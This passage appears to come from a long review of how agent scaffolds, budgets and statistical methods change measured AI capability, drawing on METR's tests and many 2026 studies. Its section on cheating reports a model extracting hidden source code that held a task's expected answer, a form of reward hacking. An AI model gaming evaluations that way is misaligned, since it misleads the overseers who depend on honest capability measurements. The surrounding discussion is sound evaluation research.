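| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| AWM | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| ASI | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The plain agent had the highest average with every model. With Gemini and Qwen it also used the fewest tokens, so those results meet the condition for ruling out a gain at that budget. With GPT-5.4-mini it used slightly more tokens than AWM and 11% more than ReasoningBank, which leaves some doubt about those two comparisons.

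Hajimiri and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the budgets only roughly. Token use varies from task to task and among the three modules, so they had no single figure to match and limited the number of steps instead. On a small number of tasks, the plain agent used more tokens than an agent with a module. On many others, it could have taken more steps without exceeding that agent's token use.

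To check whether the result depended on the step limits, they gave the modules 15 steps and the plain agent 20, using Qwen on three of the four sites. The plain agent succeeded on 48.6% of tasks, using 106,000 tokens per task, and ASI, the best of the modules, succeeded on 47.4%, using 146,000. The plain agent's lead in success rate had shrunk to 1.2 percentage points, but the modules still used more tokens. On a separate set of office tasks, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both scored 55.6%, ahead of AWM at 53.5% and ASI at 48.5%.

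The plain agent differed from the others in both its step limit and its shortened page text. The researchers therefore tested the two changes separately with Gemini. Weighting each site by its number of tasks gives these averages:

| Page text | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 41.4% (73) | 45.4% (83) |
| Shortened | 42.6% (64) | 44.8% (74) |

The extra steps accounted for most of the gain in success, and the shorter text mainly saved tokens. The table also shows that with 10 steps and full page text, the same conditions as for the modules, the plain agent succeeded on 41.4% of tasks, which is at least as high as any module's average. So for Gemini, the modules produced no overall gain for a bigger budget to explain. At 10 steps, however, AWM beat the plain agent by 2 points on the forum, and ASI beat it by 4 points on the administration panel.

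Part of the trouble was that the modules could not reliably recognise a successful run. A language model judged each run, mostly from the agent's own account of it. With Gemini on the shopping site, about half the times AWM wrote a workflow, it did so after a run that had failed, and the agent then read instructions derived from its own mistakes.

### The case for measuring the whole package

The AWM and ASI papers reported that their modules improved the agents they tested, and the later study does not show that those reports were wrong. Hajimiri and colleagues accept that the gains may have been substantial with weaker models and shrunk as models improved. The tasks in their study seldom required an agent to carry information from one task to another. Memory could be worth more where later tasks depend on earlier ones, or where a company builds a library once and uses it thousands of times.

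Zhang argues that this study does not invalidate comparisons without matched budgets, since those measure the package effect. An evaluator can report comparisons both with and without matched budgets, along with the resources each arm used.

The distinction matters when a scaffold is an alternative to a better model. *GVS5H* (2026) tested a scaffold in which a model acts as its own manager, planning a programming task and handing parts of it to up to ten rounds of workers. Accuracy rose for every model, while output tokens roughly tripled. GPT-5.6-Luna with the manager matched a single call to the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra at under half the price. This is an advantage for a buyer, or for an attacker who cannot get access to the stronger model, whether or not three plain attempts by Luna would have done as well. Whether gains from extra spending should count towards a threshold depends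 on the rules on elicitation.

### Scaffolds that beat a matched baseline

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to match a multi-agent system on an equal budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that messages between agents are computed from text that a single agent could read in full, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than that text does. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best multi-agent design, debate, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but this budget was too small for useful reasoning.

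The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Models often lose track of facts in long or noisy texts, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive with a single agent in those cases. The argument also doesn't cover agents that can search for different documents, since each may find something the others never see.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain of this kind. On financial research tasks, a single agent averaged 34.9% over nine models, while a team with a coordinator, which could look through filings, news and other material in parallel, averaged 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, the same kind of team scored 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. Across all the paper's benchmarks, extra agents tended to stop helping once a single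 agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same maximum number of iterations in total, but actual use differed. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the coordinated team 27.7, and that Kim and colleagues describe no enforced limit on tokens per task. By the rule above, the financial result does not show whether the team would beat a single agent that used as much compute.

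Forcing the single agent to continue might not be a fair test either. In their later work on agent leaderboards, Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. A better baseline would use the spare budget for separate attempts. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this, a team whose members worked alone and whose answers a program joined together. It scored roughly 55%, about 57% higher than the single agent in relative terms. So about 20 of the 28 points gained over the single agent came without any communication, and coordination added perhaps another 8.

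Other positive results come with similar conditions. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) compares several methods across a range of budgets. Voting stopped improving sooner than the multi-agent methods, especially on complicated tasks. The gains over a single chain of reasoning reached 7.1 points, at 20 times its computation. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a web agent that builds reusable skills. With every method capped at 10 basic actions, the agent succeeded on 19.8% of tasks and the better of two rivals on 13.2%. At 30 actions, the figures were 42.7% and 31.6%. The cap excludes the roughly 500 model calls needed to build the skills beforehand, and those calls matter to an attacker who faces an unfamiliar target only once.

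Even a clear win over a matched baseline can mislead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for each four-choice question among five agents, who had to pool it to find the right answer. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote over 30 independent answers scored 1.0% on nearly the same number of tokens. But random guessing would score 25%, and the sham debate, in which agents received irrelevant messages, scored 24.8%. Each agent's evidence pointed towards a wrong answer, and the irrelevant messages probably helped by making the agents less likely to stick with it. A single call that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%, so the model could solve the problem, but the agents failed to pool their evidence.

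Feedback from outside the model is a more promising source of real gains. *KernelGenBench* (2026) asked models to write fast, low-level programs for graphics chips and similar hardware. On one group of tasks, a scaffold that showed the model its error messages for a fixed number of rounds solved 24%, while independent attempts solved 28%. When both methods failed, successive programs from the scaffold were 88% similar, compared with 36% for independent attempts, which suggests that the model kept revising one flawed approach. An agent that could run and debug its programs freely solved 87% of the whole benchmark, 27 points more than the fixed scaffold, but it also differed from that scaffold in other ways. To attribute the gain to debugging, an evaluator would have to give independent attempts the same number of tokens as the agent and select the best attempt using the same tests.

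## METR's tests of its own agents

An evaluator may find that a model can't yet do something dangerous only because the scaffold is poor. This matters a great deal to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do without human help. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give it access to their models. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It based this judgment on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of its own measurements. If a better scaffold would have made those measurements much higher, the extrapolation started too low. METR's example protocol adds a safety margin for such improvements, and METR has tried to find out how large they might be.

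### Training against scaffolding in 2024

In March 2024, METR reported tests of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer might keep improving a model after an evaluation, or a thief might steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and build a better agent. METR wanted a rough idea of how much either could gain from modest effort. Its staff wrote four scaffolds of rising complexity:

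- "Basic" had a short prompt and let the model run Bash and Python commands.
- "Chat" did the same through OpenAI's message format and its built-in way of calling functions.
- "All tools" added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images.
- "All tools + RM" had the model propose eight actions at every step. A reward model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among them.

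The agents attempted 195 tasks. Seventeen involved repairing a broken server, and others involved writing a small web service or answering difficult science questions. Only two were hacking exercises, so the results are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities.

All 195 tasks were held out, meaning METR had not used them while developing or training its agents. It dropped some candidate tasks because it had used them this way. Without this rule, a developer can fix an agent's failures on particular tasks and then count the fixes as general skill.

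The main results compare GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's post-training, the stage that teaches a raw text predictor to follow instructions.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic | 5 ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic | 30 ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, all tools + RM | 38 ± 6 |

Post-training added 25 or 26 points (depending on rounding), about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own extra tools and ranking of actions added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so these additions may have had no effect or may have raised success by half.

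Extra budget is unlikely to explain the 8-point gain, from 30% to 38%. Every agent had the same cap of 500,000 tokens per task, and success had levelled off by that point. METR chose the cap to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. But the gain is still the combined effect of a new message format, new tools, new prompts and the reward model.

METR also ran two agents written by others, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent did very poorly until METR gave it the basic scaffold's handling of long outputs and stalled commands. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. The two agents' own developers might have got better results from them. METR could not use Reflexion or LATS, because those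 agents rely on submitting several answers and being told whether each is right, and METR's tasks allowed only one submission.

METR lists reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. The gains may look too large because METR favoured tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, although it held the tasks out from development. For some task families, it first tried an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent had some success. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so some of the 25 points may reflect too little work on the baseline.

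The tests may underestimate the possible gains because OpenAI had probably already trained its models on similar tasks. More dangerous tasks could be less like what the models were trained on, which would leave more room for easy improvements. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, whereas someone who stole the weights would have more options. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. It expected "substantial headroom to remain" and called its results inconclusive. The results are now mainly of historical interest because developers train current models extensively to act as agents.

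### Claude Code and Codex in 2026

By 2026 the obvious rivals to METR's scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex, commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed to get good programming work out of their own models. In METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic tested whether they would raise models' scores on METR's tests.

METR's main score is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

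METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with a scaffold called Triframe. Before every action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Jurkovic ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same suite. Codex is a simple loop with a better file-editing tool, while Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, with instructions to keep a to-do list.

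METR compared the horizons using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, as Huang did for skill files. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. There were also no major improvements from the products in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A technical fault could have hidden an advantage for the products, so Jurkovic looked for tasks on which they did far worse than METR's scaffolds and read the transcripts. In some cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and he rescored those runs. This search could find errors that hurt Claude Code and Codex but not errors that hurt ReAct and Triframe, so any resulting bias favours the products. That makes their failure to outperform METR's scaffolds more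 convincing. He also had a language model scan all the runs for cheating, and checked the flagged ones by hand.

The token budget was another possible handicap. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, regardless of scaffold. Jurkovic plotted each agent's score at smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still improving near its limit. This is hard to interpret because the agents could see how many tokens they had left and may have waited until the end to submit. He therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, which is good evidence that the original budget had not limited Claude Code's performance much.

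The tests may have handicapped the agents in other ways. Jurkovic thought that prompts telling the agents not to give up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex, might also have used that scaffold better than GPT-5 did, though he doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon.

### When a null result shows equivalence

Neither percentage measures the size of the difference. Let R be the time horizon with Claude Code divided by the time horizon with ReAct. A share of 50.7% means that the estimate of R is close to 1, but the 95% interval could still be as narrow as 0.9 to 1.1 or as wide as 0.4 to 2.5. The narrow interval would show that the choice of scaffold hardly matters for this model, whereas with the wide one, Claude Code might still more than double the model's time horizon.

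METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the suite of 228 tasks, estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. If both scaffolds' horizons were this uncertain and METR had measured them on unrelated tasks, the interval for R would run from about 0.35 to 2.8. The true interval should be narrower, because both agents attempted the same tasks, and an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both estimates.

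In January 2026, METR reported the results of moving its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a system called Inspect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. The intervals around these estimates overlapped so much that the differences looked like noise, but when METR paired the scores by task, it found that both models had done significantly better in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The effect may be small, since the two systems gave nearly equal horizons for both models on the newer task suite.

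To support a claim of "no important difference", an evaluator needs a margin like the one Moseley and colleagues set for knee pain. METR's data offer a natural scale. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would be worth more than four months of progress, and one that multiplied it by 1.5 would be worth about eleven weeks. Suppose the evaluator chooses 1.5 as the margin before seeing the results. The standard equivalence test then asks whether the whole 90% interval for R satisfies

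1/1.5 < R < 1.5.

The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two tests, one against a large gain and one against a large loss, each allowing a 5% chance of error. If the interval extends beyond either limit, the evaluator has not shown equivalence, even if the difference is not significant.

An evaluator worried about underestimating a model only needs to rule out a large gain. METR could test for this with the bootstrap samples it already has, by counting those in which Claude Code's horizon is at least 1.5 times ReAct's. If fewer than 5% of samples met that threshold, METR could say with reasonable confidence that switching to Claude Code would not have raised the horizon that much. By this standard, GPT-5's result may be more reassuring than Opus 4.5's. Triframe outperformed Codex in 85.5% of samples, which is poor evidence that the two are equal but suggests that Codex would not have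 revealed much more capability.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran this kind of test on 445 tasks in repairing faults in public software. They compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool. With Claude Opus 5.5, on the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed, Claude Code scored 2.0 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 3.9. This interval excludes zero but lies within 5 points of it, which is evidence that there is a difference and that it is small. Averaged over four models, the gap was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

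The gap for Opus 5.5 is small partly because the model solved more than 93% of these tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference between scaffolds. Liu and Han found larger differences with some other models, so a bound for one model doesn't carry over to another.

Liu and Han also reran the same scaffold with nothing changed, a control missing from METR's comparison. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. METR runs each task six times, so it could make a similar check by dividing the ReAct runs into two groups of three and comparing their horizons. Liu and Han also show that with 45 tasks they would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, whereas with 445 they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

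Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, as Huang's test of skill files suggested. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private programming tasks, with Anthropic's own scaffold and with a neutral one that works with any company's models. Anthropic's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower, but the 95% interval, from −10.0 to 7.5, is too wide to show that the two are equivalent within 5 points. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so another study should test it on new tasks. He also deliberately included many tasks on which two companies' scaffolds had given different results, so the averages are a poor guide to ordinary programming work. An attacker who needs only one kind of task could still gain from a scaffold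 that shows no advantage on average.

### Agents that expect a human user

Sceptics of METR's results argue that its simple, general scaffolds must hold models back, given how much work companies have put into their products. They can also object that the February comparison ran Claude Code and Codex with nobody there to answer the agent, whereas programmers mostly use these products interactively, checking the work and correcting the agent as it goes. A scaffold that performs badly unattended might still show what a model can do when working with a competent person. A scaffold built for long unattended work might also reveal more of a model's abilities than either product or METR's own agents.

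METR agrees that the products are mostly interactive and uses this to explain why they did not do better. Jurkovic's transcripts fit that explanation. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, although no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, concluded at the last step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited how often the agent could query a function, it used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results. A programmer watching might have prevented all three mistakes.

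METR's answer is convincing for the question it studied, whether its estimates of unattended work would rise if it switched to these products. The tests don't measure how much a skilled attacker could do while steering Claude Code by hand. To measure that, an evaluator would need people in every condition, including one with a plain scaffold and one without AI. Otherwise, the evaluator would count human skill as part of the scaffold's effect.

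The possibility of a better unattended scaffold is harder to dismiss, because METR tested only existing products. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* gives some reason to think that simple improvements remain. A prompt change consistently raised agents' scores on its optimization tasks, including with GPT-5.5. At one budget, the prompted agents used about 1.3 times as many tokens on optimization but fewer labels (the known answers the task supplied). Simple scaffold changes that pushed agents to use more resources only wasted them. So making an agent work longer is not enough to find the remaining improvements, and a few failed attempts to improve a scaffold do not show that it cannot be improved.

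### Cheating and longer tasks

Later in 2026, METR ran into a problem that could make scaffold comparisons much harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted such runs:

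| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

In ICH's terms, cheating is an intercurrent event, and each row estimates a different quantity. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the agent solves tasks within the rules. This may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removed all data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

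METR also believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Suppose two scaffolds help a model solve tasks equally well, but one's prompt stresses the final score and the other's stresses the rules. The model may cheat more with the score-focused prompt. That scaffold will then look worse if cheating counts as failure and better if it counts as success. A comparison of scaffolds should therefore report the cheating rate in each arm and the results under more than one way of counting cheating.

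The suite that Jurkovic used is also too easy for the newest models. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, whereas Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had horizons of roughly five and four hours. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Scaffolds that help an agent plan or remember could matter more on these tasks than on the older ones, but METR's *Notes*, which lists its shorter research updates up to 16 November 2026, includes no comparison of scaffolds after the one in February.

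## Factorial comparisons of scaffolds and models

METR ran Claude Code with Anthropic's models and Codex with OpenAI's, so its results could not show whether either product would have worked well with the other company's models. A factorial design can show this because the evaluator runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. The evaluator can then separate the average effects of model and scaffold and detect any interaction between them, meaning that a scaffold's benefit depends on the model.

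### When the best scaffold depends on the model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. The table shows the percentage of 63 hard command-line tasks that two of the models completed in two of the scaffolds.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 30.2 | 43.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 60.3 | 54.8 |
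| Average | 53.2 | 45.2 | 49.2 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

Claude's average is 5.6 points below the overall average of 49.2%, and OpenHands' is 4.0 points above it. Without any interaction between model and scaffold, Claude in OpenHands would therefore score 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6%. It scored 57.1%, so the interaction is 9.5 points. OpenHands beat PI by 8 points on average, but Claude scored 27 points higher in OpenHands than in PI, and GPT scored 11 points lower.

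Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the models reverses between scaffolds, but they scored only one run per task. If the runs are treated as independent, GPT leads by 30 points in PI (95% interval 14 to 47), and Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands (95% interval −9 to 25), which could be due to chance. The scaffold clearly changed the gap between the models, which is an interaction, but the evidence that it reversed their ranking is weaker.

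In the logs, such interactions seem to arise partly from how scaffolds handle stuck commands and repeated errors. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs with PI on two of the task sets got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi completed 11% of the command-line tasks in OpenHands and 29% in a scaffold called openJiuwen. An evaluator who used only OpenHands would have underestimated Kimi, partly because of this rule.

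### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace tested three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next. The plan was for five models to attempt each question three times in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs.

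The baseline was the ReAct loop. In the planner–actor–rater scaffold, the model plans, carries out the plan with tools, and then judges whether the answer is good enough. In the planner–executor scaffold, it writes one plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, counting crashed runs as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Planner–executor | Best minus worst |
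|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

A software fault ended many of the Claude runs. Without those runs, the gap grows to 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, and the Opus figure is Starace's headline result.

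Starace registered four predictions before collecting the data. One was that the choice of scaffold would change at least one model's score by 10 points or more on the easier questions (Level 1). This was correct, as Haiku answered 46% of these questions correctly with ReAct and 23% with the planner–executor.

He also predicted that the three flagship models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku. A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affected the models differently, but Starace rejected the prediction because Opus had the largest gap of all. That result is not decisive, because at Level 2, with the faulty runs removed, the flagship models' gaps still averaged 17 points, against 24 for the other two. Five models are too few to establish a trend either way.

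The prediction that planner–actor–rater would beat ReAct only on the harder questions held for some Claude models. At Level 2 it scored 14.0 points higher than ReAct with Opus (95% interval 6.2 to 22.1) and 11.2 points higher with Haiku (2.3 to 20.2), but the gains with Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. Starace expected the planner–executor to help most on questions with attached documents. In four of ten comparisons it helped less on those questions than on the others, and excluding the faulty runs removed the one favourable result. Only 16 questions had such attachments, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 questions among them correctly with ReAct.

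### Different tools, lost runs and no reasoning

The ReAct baseline used a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. At Level 2, agents made 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, 9 with planner–actor–rater and 6 with planner–executor. Much of that difference may come from operating a browser.

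The planner–actor–rater and the planner–executor had identical tools, so comparing them tests the design of the loop more cleanly. Without the faulty runs, planner–actor–rater led by these amounts at Level 2:

| Model | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2 | 16.8 to 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | −4.3 to 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.3 | −3.5 to 6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9 | −18.6 to −3.5 |
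| GPT-5.5 | −4.3 | −8.9 to 0.8 |

Opus's 28-point gap nearly disappears, so most or all of it could come from the tools. The best evidence that the loop itself matters comes from Haiku and Gemini, which perform better with opposite designs. Among the Claude models, the loop matters less as the model gets stronger, as Starace had predicted. One pair of scaffolds can't settle whether scaffold design matters more for stronger models, but the experiment gives that claim little support.

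The software fault also affected the scaffolds unevenly. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended the run. This happened 314 times, always with the planner–actor–rater or the planner–executor. Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 attempts this way with planner–actor–rater, and none with ReAct. Planner–actor–rater's true score is therefore between 69.8%, if all 43 would have failed, and 86.4%, if all 43 would have succeeded. Its lead over ReAct is between 14 and 31 points.

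Dropping the faulty runs gives 28 points, but this assumes that the lost attempts would have succeeded as often as the others. They would probably have succeeded less often. Starace traced the fault to runs in which the software had already cut earlier web addresses from the context to save space, and an agent is more likely to run that long on a hard question.

Starace planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but switched this off because the cost was unpredictable. It was off in every condition, so the comparison between scaffolds is still fair, but the comparison may not apply to models as people normally use them. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan could help a model that can't reason beforehand, and add little for one that plans anyway. The same problem arose in the ORBITA trials, which tested stents in patients with and without angina drugs.

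### Why the best scaffold looks too good

The gap between the best and worst scaffold can never be negative, so chance alone makes it positive, and its confidence interval will nearly always exclude zero. Starace calls GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap of 5.8 points (95% interval 1.9 to 13.2) a borderline case because the interval excludes zero. But the intervals for all three pairwise differences between scaffolds include zero. Judging from the width of those intervals, three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 4 points. A better test shuffles the scaffold labels within each question many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

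The bias grows with the number of scaffolds. Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 30%, and an evaluator runs each once on 50 tasks. The standard error of one score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best scaffold will therefore score about 30 + 1.54 × 6.5 = 40%, and the worst about 20%. A report could truthfully state that the best scaffold solved twice as many tasks as the worst, even though all ten are equally good. With 500 tasks, the best would score about 33%.

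This example assumes that every task is equally hard. If the model always solved 15 of the 50 tasks and never solved the other 35, every scaffold would score exactly 30%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so the bias is usually smaller than the formula implies.

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) calls this bias by its established name, the optimizer's curse. NAAIMES's remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report on another. In the example, the chosen scaffold would then average 30% on the fresh tasks. A single score on 50 fresh tasks is imprecise, though, with a margin of error of about 13 points. An evaluator with few tasks can choose the scaffold on one half and test it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two test scores. If the evaluator keeps changing the scaffold after seeing results on the fresh tasks, those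 tasks no longer count as fresh.

Programs that rewrite scaffolds automatically provide a good test of the remedy because they try many versions. In 115 of 162 runs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final scaffold's score on the test tasks was lower than the best score during the search. Harder test tasks could explain some of this. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used 45 tasks to rewrite scaffolds, 10 to choose among them and 34 to test the winners. The original and rewritten scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the test tasks, although the same method produced gains when the researchers tested on the search tasks. With 34 test tasks, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

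Fresh tasks don't help if they share a flaw with the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes 89% of the average gain from automatic rewriting to overfitting. Some rewritten scaffolds contained fixed recipes for the way the benchmark generated its problems, and the most extreme of these scaffolds no longer called the model. Such a scaffold can also do well on held-out problems from the same generator, so the reporting tasks should come from a different source where possible.

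### A scaffold that hid the answer options

A factorial experiment can show that a scaffold changed a score without showing why. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

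Two of the scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a pair of agents in which one criticises the other, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had set an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance, and the 90% intervals for both scaffolds lay within it. METR's comparison lacked this kind of test. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and combines the answers. It lowered the score from 75.9% to 68.6%.

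Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs. The original question contained recognisable options in half of these runs, but only 8 of the 423 calls that worked on part of a question contained any. The final call received the full question, but it had to choose an option using answers that other calls had written without the options.

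Gringras then restored the options to every call and ran five of the models on 200 questions. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
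| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

An earlier summary by Gringras put the recovered share at 40–89%, and the revised analysis gives 40–91% for four models and nothing for Llama. These shares are imprecise, and the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. They also don't cleanly separate harm caused by the change of format from harm caused by worse reasoning, because the restored prompts also told the model to consider the options. Still, for most of these models, much of the apparent loss of safety was an artifact of how the scaffold presented the questions.

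Gringras did not test dangerous capabilities, but the same fault could mislead evaluators of those capabilities in the opposite direction. If a scaffold dropped the answer options from a multiple-choice test of knowledge about pathogens, for example, the model would probably score lower and look less dangerous.

Averaging over models also hid opposite effects. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's rate of independent answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. A study without the full grid could have reported a large harm, a large benefit or no effect, depending on which models it included.

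### How well scaffolds agree about models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order, using nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues maintain. Its measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is roughly the expected correlation between models' scores in two different scaffolds on the same tasks. A value of 1 means that the two scaffolds' results agree completely on the differences between models, and 0 means that results in one scaffold give no information about results in the other.

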